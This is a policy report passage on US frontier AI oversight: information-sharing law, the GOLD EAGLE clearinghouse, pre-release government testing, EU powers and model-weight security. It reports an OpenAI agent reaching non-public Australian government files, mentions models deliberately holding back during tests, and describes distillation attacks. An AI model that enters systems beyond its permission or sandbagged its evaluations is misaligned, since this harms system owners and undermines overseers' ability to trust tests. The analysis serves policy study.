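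Congress wrote the law to last ten years, and it expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it in November 2025, but only through January 30, 2026. On February 3, after another short lapse, Congress renewed it through September 30 and this time made the renewal retroactive to the original expiry, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). In September 2026 a stopgap funding bill extended it to December. The law has had four expiry dates in less than fifteen months. Retroactive cover gives some reassurance to a company that shared information during a gap, but the company could not have counted on it at the time.

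A long renewal has support in both parties. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He told Roll Call, in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), that he would support a long renewal if it included his amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, has accused him of confusing the Act with the agency that shares its initials.

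Supporters have tried to bypass the committee. The House put a ten-year extension into its annual defense bill, and 35 business associations asked Congress on November 1 to keep it (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 2026). The provision would also add a definition of AI to the Act and require the government to be able to share threat indicators in real time. But the defense bill faced other problems, including a dispute about the Iran war. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first step toward a vote on a larger bill that might include the extension (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026). He had not yet released the text.

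The evidence that companies depend on the Act is mixed. Wiley Rein credits it with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against American telecommunications networks, in which companies and agencies worked together and passed information to 80 other countries. The FBI praised that collaboration, but it is unclear how much of it would have happened without the Act. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing during the year of short extensions. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations that were not yet sharing from starting. This possible effect on newcomers matters for frontier AI because most of the channels under discussion are new.

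The Act's coverage is a bigger problem than its expiry date. Daniel thinks its current definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to report about cyber threats, though he would add terms for newer dangers such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. But asking a model about biological viruses is not a cyber attack, so the Act would probably not protect the developer in the first example, even with a ten-year renewal.

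### Five designs

Several proposals would create a better route for this information, and one design is already operating.

| Design | What it handles | Who receives it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Threat Fusion Center | Classified intelligence and company findings, starting with biology | A standing center that officials and companies govern together | Needs cleared staff, secure computers and probably new law |
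| Federal fusion point | AI risk information | One designated part of the government | A contact point alone removes no legal risk |
| Expanded existing channels | Threat intelligence, security advice, sensitive findings about models | The Frontier Model Forum for companies, a Commerce Department body for the government | Recipients with different powers and priorities |
| Industry sharing center | Mainly attacks and software flaws | A body serving its member companies | Poorly suited to weapons intelligence |
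| AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Software flaws | The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department | Does not cover suspicious users or weapons intelligence |

Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center is the most ambitious design. It would have its own cleared staff, classified computing and secure facilities, and could pass on reports and test models against secret intelligence. Companies and the government would share the costs and lend it people. She sees an opportunity in NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum, which gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships on threat intelligence and related matters. But she says the nondisclosure, security and antitrust agreements must be in place before the center opens. Those agreements, slow clearances and a possible change in export law make the quick results she wants hard to achieve.

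The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed a simpler option, a single "federal fusion point" for information about AI risks. A developer with an urgent finding would know whom to call. This contact could start work long before a full center was ready, and the center could take over the role later. Like Winter and Bullock, the institute also wants a reserve corps of experts. The government would vet them in advance, so the corps could supply some of the cleared people that any classified channel needs.

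CSET prefers to build on existing organizations. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, could help its members share information and could act as their contact with national security agencies. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative has already run exercises for AI-related cyberattacks and could share more intelligence with developers. CSET suggests that either CAISI or the Bureau of Industry and Security receive reports of sensitive findings about a model's abilities and pass them to agencies that can act.

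The choice between those two bodies matters because the Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls. A developer worried that its report might break those rules would be sending it to the agency that could punish it. CAISI doesn't enforce them and already works with developers. CSET also wants a secure line for employees to report that their company is breaking its stated commitments, which would bring in reports the company had decided not to send.

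An industry sharing center for AI would follow the model of the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which companies in banking, power and other industries warn one another about attacks. A Senate working group suggested in 2024 that AI might need such a center, and CSET regards one as a more comprehensive version of what the Frontier Model Forum could do. The center could quickly warn developers about a stolen password or a new hacking method. Hersman would limit it to warnings of this kind and send classified threats elsewhere. This division seems sensible, since a center that had to protect weapons intelligence would have to exclude many of the engineers who need ordinary security warnings.

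### The clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) directed the Treasury to work with CISA, the NSA and the National Cyber Director to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws to avoid duplicate work, checks that reported flaws are real, and helps decide which to fix first. The order also covers the defense of government networks, early access to models and the prosecution of AI-assisted hacking.

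On July 14, 2026, the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a system that handles reports of software flaws, such as a flaw that a developer's model finds in software many banks use. The White House said the system had already begun to receive reports. According to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), GOLD EAGLE collects and sorts these reports, then sends selected ones to an older platform called VINCE. There the software's maker and outside coordinators can work on a fix before the flaw becomes public, and in some cases the person reporting it can remain anonymous.

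Carnegie Mellon University runs VINCE through a federally funded research center, which must stay free of conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies. These rules give companies some reason to trust the center with trade secrets. The arrangement is slightly awkward because the Defense Department sponsors the center while the Treasury leads the clearinghouse, and such centers have only limited authority to work for agencies other than their sponsors.

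Companies had less reason to trust the clearinghouse itself. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that courts might later order participants to hand over the data, and that some exchanges might fall outside the 2015 Act. While lobbying for the Act's renewal, several industry associations told House leaders that the administration had said GOLD EAGLE depends on the Act's protections, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

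In August, CISA and the Treasury released software for screening the reports. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government had promised too much but agreed that the program could help organizations decide what to fix first. According to CISA official Jay Gazlay, whose remarks MeriTalk reported in *CISA Official*, the platform was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases by October 28, with an AI system to sort them.

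The clearinghouse may find it harder to sort reports than to collect them. Gazlay said that organizations can safely ignore most software flaws, but he also described how his team had used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor flaw into one that lets an attacker run programs on someone else's computer. A flaw that is safe to ignore today may become urgent when a better model comes out, so the clearinghouse would have to keep reassessing old reports.

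### The Medicare case

A 2026 case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, tested voluntary reporting in practice. On June 18, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, reached non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on September 10, 84 days after the agent reached the files.

Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the intrusion. If it found out on August 1, it took 44 days to notice and another 40 to tell the government. If it found out on August 31, the figures are 74 and 10. A safe harbor or a firewall could have affected only the second period, because these protections make a company more willing to report an intrusion but don't help it notice one. Shortening the first period would have required OpenAI to watch its agents more closely, or Australian officials to detect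 the intrusion themselves.

European data protection law generally gives organizations 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell a regulator. The same deadline would have required OpenAI to report the incident to Australia at least a week earlier than it did, and more than a month earlier if it learned of the incident at the start of August. A purely voluntary system allows delays this long, though one case cannot establish how common they are.

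OpenAI was also reporting on its own agent rather than passing on a tip about a suspicious customer. A broad firewall could let a developer escape the consequences of an intrusion by reporting it. A narrower rule would stop officials from using the report itself as evidence but let them investigate the intrusion by other means. The Australian government might reject even the narrower rule, since the files were its own.

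The American designs would have helped Australia little anyway. The 2015 Act protects sharing among companies and with government bodies in the United States, and GOLD EAGLE serves American infrastructure. Hersman proposes connecting her center to institutes such as UK AISI and perhaps later to the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that includes Australia. She expects export controls to make this difficult. Without such a connection, a developer whose agent enters a foreign government's system has to find the right official in that country and decide how much to tell them.

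## Government testing before a model is released

Testing a model before release can help officials find dangers while the developer can still fix the model, delay it or restrict who can use it. Incident reports usually reach officials after something has gone wrong. Since 2024 the United States has set up two voluntary routes for such tests. CAISI runs one under agreements with individual companies. Executive Order 14409 created the other in June 2026 and gave the National Security Agency the leading role.

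### CAISI's agreements

The American arrangement began in August 2024, when CAISI announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. The Trump administration kept both agreements but renegotiated them to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and its AI Action Plan. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* linked the new agreements to a promise the administration made in July 2025 and to officials' growing alarm about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

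NIST says the agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterward and other research. The later assessments are useful because the public often gets around a model's safeguards in ways that testers missed. Microsoft said it would work with government scientists to probe its models for unexpected behavior and build shared datasets and procedures for testing them. Microsoft has a similar agreement with UK AISI.

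NIST's count of more than 40 completed evaluations appears to include tests done after release, so it is a poor measure of how many models officials saw beforehand. If all of these evaluations came after the first agreements, CAISI completed about two a month.

The May announcement also named CAISI as the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. Four weeks later, the president signed an order that gave the most important decision about new models to a different agency. Tom's Hardware had noted in May that it was unclear how CAISI's agreements would interact with a review process created by executive order.

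### The route in Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, signed on June 2, gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a new process. The Defense Department was to act through the NSA, and Homeland Security through CISA. The process has five steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities, and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
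2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model crosses the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A developer can ask about a model it is still building.
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners to receive the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses.
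5. The developer releases the model more widely. The order sets no date for this and gives officials no vote on it.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, although press accounts often describe it as a period before public release. If officials received a model on March 1 and used the full period, partners could have it on March 31 and the public would get it later. The order does not limit how long partners can have the model before the public does.

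An earlier version was more demanding. In early May, the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which cited the New York Times. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first without blocking their release, and the president eventually signed something close to this. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. That version had a 90-day window, according to the Miami Herald's *White House orders early access to new OpenAI models*.

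The difference between a 90-day and a 30-day review window is large in this industry. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. At that pace, a company whose models were all above the threshold would have about four under review at any time with the 90-day window, but only one or two with the 30-day window.

Section 3(c) gives agencies no authority to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing a model, so the process is not a license. But the clause applies only to Section 3, and Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls against Anthropic ten days after the signing without contradicting the order. Section 5 also prevents companies from suing the government under the order, so a developer would need another legal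 basis to sue if officials mishandled its model.

Critics have questioned whether even the first two steps are voluntary. The NSA can benchmark a model without the developer's consent and need not always share the result, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all." He is right about the label, but the NSA still needs a copy of the model to test. It can get a released model as any customer would, but it depends on the developer for an unreleased one. This is because existing national security laws offer "no obvious basis" for forcing a company to submit a model, according to Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*. He thinks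 a voluntary process is the most a president can create without Congress.

Ropes & Gray point out that the final decision belongs to the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than to a civilian body like NIST. The NSA probably knows more than any other American agency about how states break into computers, so it is a sensible judge of cyber capabilities. But intelligence agencies rarely publish their methods. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses would fall outside it, though CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

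### An unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on August 1. Two days later, a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. White House staff went through the final version with invited companies on August 4. Nothing in the order makes the framework itself secret, but the administration had still not published it by October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote about the resulting uncertainty in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* for the legal publication Lawfare.

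Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. During the review, officials would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.

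These terms address theft, one of developers' worries about early access. A government copy of an unreleased model gives spies another target, and detailed logs would at least help investigators after a leak. The vague definitions are harder to defend. There is some justification for keeping the threshold secret, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below it, and foreign governments could learn what the NSA considers dangerous. Neither reason explains why the companies at the briefing could not get a clear answer about which models the government wanted to see.

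The framework does not apply to open models, whose weights anyone can download. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy said that the framework was never the right tool for advanced open models from Chinese companies, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. A voluntary American process could hardly reach them. But the exclusion also covers American open models. Early testing is especially valuable for open models because nobody can recall their weights once thousands of people have copied them, whereas a company can add safeguards to a closed model after release or withdraw it.

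Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and that small and open-source developers fear customers will come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. A small developer cannot earn that approval if its models are not advanced enough for the government to review, and it cannot learn the standard to prepare for it.

The choice of trusted partners raises a similar problem. A hospital network or bank that gets a powerful model early can use it to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers have the same tool. An organization that is left out has to wait, and there are no public criteria for qualifying. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that NIST publish criteria based on the function an organization performs. This would be fairly easy, since a list of eligible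 functions would reveal little about the classified tests.

The Federation also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research centers as independent assessors, while the government still makes the final decision. Like the center that runs VINCE, these centers have rules against conflicts of interest with companies, but they are less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of them, so an assessor might hesitate to tell its sponsor that a benchmark was poor.

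### Models that officials have reviewed

The clearest case of a completed review is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model. Altman called the process productive and noted that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." Astra was an obvious candidate for review because, according to OpenAI (2026), it is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework, which means that with the right tools and access it can find previously unknown security flaws.

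OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 30 days after the White House briefing. A full-length review under the finished framework would therefore have had to start the day of the briefing, unless officials already had the model through CAISI or some other channel. Altman did not say how long the review lasted, what it found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

Other cases are less certain. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that Anthropic gave American bodies early access to Mythos 5.1. Citing Politico, it also reported that the White House wanted American agencies to test Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna before any foreign partner saw them. Anthropic and OpenAI launched those models on September 22. These reports make it likely that each model was reviewed, but not necessarily under the framework, because CAISI's agreements also allow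 early tests.

Outsiders may never learn the full list of reviews, because neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that it took place, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. By August, members of Congress were also asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, according to an Associated Press story in N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*.

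### What testers can learn in 30 days

A test's value depends partly on which version of the model the testers receive. CAISI often gets versions with reduced safeguards, but testers also need the finished version to judge how easily a customer could get it to do something dangerous.

At the August briefing, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing that late makes the findings more relevant, because a model can change considerably late in training, but it leaves little time to fix problems. If testers find a serious problem in the fourth week, the company can still add a filter, restrict the model to certain customers or postpone the launch. Retraining the model would probably take longer than the time left.

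Testers can also learn more if they can see how the company made the model. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four private assessors access to its source code, training data and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. NIST's announcement about CAISI's agreements mentions models with fewer safeguards but no comparable access to a company's internal records. An official who can only give the model tasks and read its answers would find it harder to tell whether the model had failed at a task or deliberately held back.

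Computing power limits how much testers can try. If a model takes a dangerous action in one out of every 1,000 attempts at a task, testers who run the task 1,000 times have about a 63 percent chance of seeing the action at least once. They need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance. If each run lasts four hours, that is 12,000 hours of running time. With ten of the 30 days set aside for preparation and writing up, 480 hours remain, so the testers must run 25 copies of the model day and night. They would need 250 copies to have the same chance of seeing an action that occurs once in 10,000 attempts. One person spending ten minutes on each record would need more than twelve weeks to review all 3,000, though software could pick out the suspicious ones.

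These numbers are invented, but they suggest why a developer's help with computing can matter as much as access to the model. CAISI has little money of its own for computers or people. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year. If it spent all of that on two evaluations a month, each would get a little over $400,000. CAISI also gets help from experts at other agencies.

The center has also struggled to keep a leader. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the director's job after four days in the spring of 2026. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has filled in since then. The Burns case suggests a hiring problem that a larger budget would not solve. Many of the people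 who know how to test a frontier model learned at a frontier developer, so a government that distrusts one of the leading companies loses some of the best candidates.

In June, Gizmodo described a White House directive as defanging CAISI. By November, the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Closer ties to the White House might bring the center more attention and money, but they could also make its findings less credible if people suspected that officials had softened them to please the industry.

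Even a well-staffed test before release cannot prevent every accident, because companies first use new models internally for weeks or months, and some accidents happen then. Models reportedly targeted the Australian government website during testing, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A government review that begins 30 days before trusted partners receive a model would come too late to prevent such an accident. To reduce that risk, officials would need access earlier in development, but they would then be testing a model that was still changing.

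Finally, the testers cannot stop a launch. CAISI's agreements encourage "voluntary product improvements", in NIST's phrase, and the executive order gives officials no veto. A tester who finds a serious danger can tell the company and warn other agencies. If the company goes ahead anyway, the government has to persuade it to change its mind or use some other power.

### From voluntary to expected

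A government can persuade a company to limit a release. On June 25, before the framework existed, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and according to TechSpot, Altman called the limit a short-term step and said that complying with the executive order was the most effective path to a broader release within weeks.

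Nothing in the order required OpenAI to comply. Section 3 describes how a developer and the government can choose early partners together, but it does not let officials deny the model to everyone else. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

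Ropes & Gray was already writing about the order's "mandatory implications" in June. A voluntary process could become an expected one for ordinary business reasons. A developer sells to the government, needs its goodwill on exports and wants to avoid surprises at launch. One person familiar with the framework told Axios that it depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". When every large competitor takes part, a company that declines attracts attention, and officials may suspect it has something to hide.

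If a government review causes little delay, even a small chance of being restricted for refusing can make cooperation the faster choice. The restriction on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Suppose a developer believes that refusing a review would bring a similar restriction with probability *p*, so its expected delay from refusing is 18*p* days. If the review would delay the launch by ten days, refusing is faster unless *p* is above 0.56. But if officials can test the model while the company finishes its own checks, and the delay is only two days, cooperating is faster once *p* exceeds 0.11. This holds even if the government intends no threat, because the company only has to consider a restriction possible.

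Conner's title calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. In some respects it is worse for companies than an official one. A normal licensing law has published criteria, a decision deadline and a way to appeal. A developer that feels obliged to take part in the American process has none of these protections, and its competitors cannot check whether officials treated everyone alike. The secrecy also makes it hard to know how strong the expectation is, because the public might never hear about a company that refused a review and suffered no consequences.

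A reasonable defense of the arrangement is that it started within months, whereas Congress had passed no general law on advanced AI in the three years since Altman first testified there. He told Axios he had expected lawmakers to establish a "basic framework" after he testified, and he blamed the delay on the speed of the technology and the difficulty of getting Congress to do anything large. OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for CAISI. Critics reply that new rules could help the leading developers by making it harder for smaller competitors to keep up. A law could reduce that risk by clearly exempting small companies, but in an informal system the largest developers have the most contact with the officials who decide what to expect of developers.

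### Britain and the European Union

Britain's testing is also voluntary, and it has recently become more dependent on American decisions. UK AISI tested Astra before its release but did not get Mythos 5.1. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organization outside the United States access to that model. According to ITPro, Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly asked to let American agencies test their newest models first. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

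As described, the request concerns the order of testing and does not permanently bar British access. UK AISI's test of Astra is consistent with it if American officials had already finished theirs. But if American agencies use most of the period before a launch, their British colleagues may get only a few days or none. The American government has a plausible reason for going first, since it wants to secure its own systems before more people have the model. The drawback is that UK AISI, which has a much larger budget, may not have time to find a problem that CAISI missed.

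The European Union relies on law. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose providers must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will.

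The Commission can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can require access to the model through the company's normal interface or by other means, including access to the source code. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also have the company restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A company that refuses access or ignores such a measure risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

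| Arrangement | Basis | When officials usually see the model | If the company refuses | If officials find a danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Agreement with each developer | Before release, and sometimes again afterward | CAISI cannot compel it | CAISI can tell the company and other agencies |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary framework | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | No penalty under the order, but agencies keep their other powers | Officials can ask for limits on release |
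| UK AISI | Arrangement with each developer | Often before release, sometimes after American tests | The institute cannot compel it | The institute can advise the company and ministers |
| European Commission | AI Act | Mainly after release in Europe | Fines | The Commission can require limits, withdrawal or recall |

The Commission has the strongest powers but generally sees a model later. The AI Act does not require companies to get the Commission's approval before a launch, and the Commission's power to evaluate a model is most useful once the model is on the European market. Companies that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code promise to send the Commission a report on a model's risks, generally by the time they release it. The report helps officials decide what to investigate, but they have to rely on the company's tests until they run their own.

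American and British testers can see a model earlier than the EU can because developers have chosen to let them in, and companies may share more with a body that cannot fine them. The EU has more influence over companies that do not want to cooperate. Governments could combine the two approaches by testing models voluntarily before launch and using legal powers only if a company hides a problem or refuses to fix it.

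Even the Commission's powers have a geographical limit. A developer that objects to a demand can keep its model out of Europe, though it would lose European customers. Leaving the United States would be harder, because most frontier developers have their offices, staff and computers there. American officials therefore have considerable influence even without a law that compels testing.

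## Government help in protecting models from theft and sabotage

In the third tier, security help, a government tries to prevent foreign intelligence services from copying a model, and to prevent sabotage of the computers and data behind it. The United States made a broad offer of such help in section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Companies have reason to want it because protection against a determined state costs more than most of them would choose to spend.

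### Why companies spend too little

A company whose model weights are stolen still has the model and most of its customers, and it may not know about the theft. It loses some of its lead over competitors and perhaps some of its reputation. Much of the damage falls on others, such as a hospital that the thief uses the model to attack, or a country whose rival gains a military advantage. Gekker and colleagues argue that companies therefore have little reason to pay for the strongest security. Each additional layer costs much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. A company that slows its research to improve security can also fall behind competitors that don't.

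An example with invented numbers shows where a company would stop adding security. Suppose a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, and the company can add three layers in order.

| Layer | Cost | Chance of theft falls | Worth to the company | Worth to everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $50 million | From 50 to 30 percent | $200 million | $2 billion |
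| Second | $150 million | From 30 to 20 percent | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Third | $600 million | From 20 to 12 percent | $80 million | $800 million |

A company that considers only its own losses would buy only the first layer, although all three are worth their cost for society as a whole. To get the company to buy the other two, a government would have to pay at least $50 million toward the second layer and $520 million toward the third. That $570 million would reduce the expected losses of everyone outside the company by $1.62 billion.

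The result depends heavily on how much of the loss the company bears. If it bore half of the $10 billion, it would buy the first two layers without any help. This is one reason to expect companies to fight distillation harder than espionage. A competitor that trains a cheap model on the outputs of another company's model can take that company's customers, but an intelligence service that steals the weights may never sell anything.

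### Five levels of protection

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts defenses into levels by the attackers they can probably stop. Each level builds on the ones before it, and the measures below are examples.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic access controls and prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Stronger logins, encryption of stored weights, regular security tests |
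| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Fewer copies of the weights, fewer people with access, programs to detect insider threats |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence services | Much stricter isolation, and hardware that protects the weights while the model is running |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Facilities with no connection to outside networks, physical isolation, counterintelligence support |

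The same intelligence service could be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5, but at SL5 it wants the model more. A company at SL4 could probably stop a service that treats it as one target among many, but not one that makes the company a priority and has a budget of a billion dollars. A developer that keeps the same defenses can therefore become less secure because its newest model is more worth stealing.

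In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues published estimates of how long companies would need to reach the top three security levels. By those estimates, companies that started work that month would reach SL3 in mid-2027 and SL4 between mid-2028 and mid-2029 through private investment. With government support, they would reach SL5 no earlier than mid-2031.

These timelines are expert judgments without a published calculation. They appear in a chapter that specialists wrote partly from their own knowledge. The paper used five opening interviews, a workshop of 14 experts and effort ratings from seven more experts to rank security projects, but not to estimate the timelines. A company might move faster if it made security its main goal, or need longer if it had to replace its data centers.

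The estimates imply that a typical frontier developer had not reached SL3 by mid-2026. Companies' security claims are hard to compare with RAND's scale because some companies use their own. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic said it had strengthened its security under a standard called ASL-3. At the time, the standard did not cover state-sponsored programs that specifically targeted the company, so it was well short of SL5.

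Some outsiders are more pessimistic. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) draws on the Gladstone AI report by Harris and Harris, which described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyze a data center, and another in which hackers worked out the design of a small AI model from its hardware's power consumption. Arnold, a political scientist, accepts these findings largely as Gladstone presents them, although parts of the report are redacted.

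RAND's scale measures how well a company protects its weights, so a company could score highly and still lose months of work to a saboteur who attacks its data centers without copying anything. The scale also doesn't cover distillation, because the attacker uses the model through its normal interface. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six AI companies based in China had used large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

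### What section 4(c) offers, and what companies must open up

Section 4(c) of the memorandum gave the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships are meant to protect the country's most advanced AI, including from distillation. They "may include" six kinds of help, so agencies could comply without offering all six. The memorandum does not specify what companies should give in return, but none of the help would work unless they gave the government some access.

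Threat intelligence requires the least access, although it depends on cleared staff and secure channels. The company has to tell the agency what equipment it uses and what it has noticed on its network so that officials know which warnings to send. The experts at the workshop gave intelligence sharing the second-highest importance score of any project. The September warning about distillation was a public version of this help. It reached every developer at once, but the six accused companies also learned from it that the agencies had noticed them.

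The second item, "joint AI red-team exercises", could mean trying to make a model misbehave, which CAISI's agreements already cover, or trying to break into a company's systems. Break-in exercises are more useful for protection against theft. Government hackers can imitate a hostile state better than private testers because they know methods that outsiders find hard to copy.

A company that agrees to a test break-in by an intelligence agency has to let the agency study its defenses and learn where they fail. The agency may be reluctant to explain how it got in, since that could expose a method it uses abroad. The company might then learn that it is vulnerable without learning how to fix the problem. Gekker and colleagues recognize that such exercises must protect both sides' secrets and still produce advice the company can use. An agreement could set a deadline for reporting each weakness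 and require the agency to give up any access it had gained.

Personnel vetting places the greatest burden on individual employees. An ordinary background check covers little more than criminal records and past jobs. A security clearance investigation also covers finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and it may include a polygraph test. Officials could instead run only some of these checks, such as one for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance.

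The company would have to tell the government who can access its model weights. It might also lose some control over who does sensitive work, because the memorandum refers only to "assisting with personnel vetting" and does not specify whether officials could veto an engineer or only advise the company.

Two recent cases explain the interest in vetting. In one, a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. In the other, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that, according to the complaint, staff used the room to discuss confidential research, product plans and dealings with the government. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, cited the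 case in a warning about espionage but did not say a state was behind it.

The allegation is unproven, and vetting might not have prevented the incident. If true, it shows that an insider can collect valuable secrets, including the government's, without accessing the model weights.

Vetting also produces false alarms. Suppose 2,000 employees can access the weights and two are spies. If the checks catch 80 percent of spies and wrongly flag 5 percent of everyone else, they will flag about 100 innocent people and, on average, fewer than two spies. If the company first cuts access to 200 people, the same checks will flag about ten innocent people, and the spies may lose their access before anyone investigates them. RAND's 2024 report makes reducing access a priority, and a company can do that without the government. The workshop's experts disagreed much more about background checks than about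 intelligence sharing.

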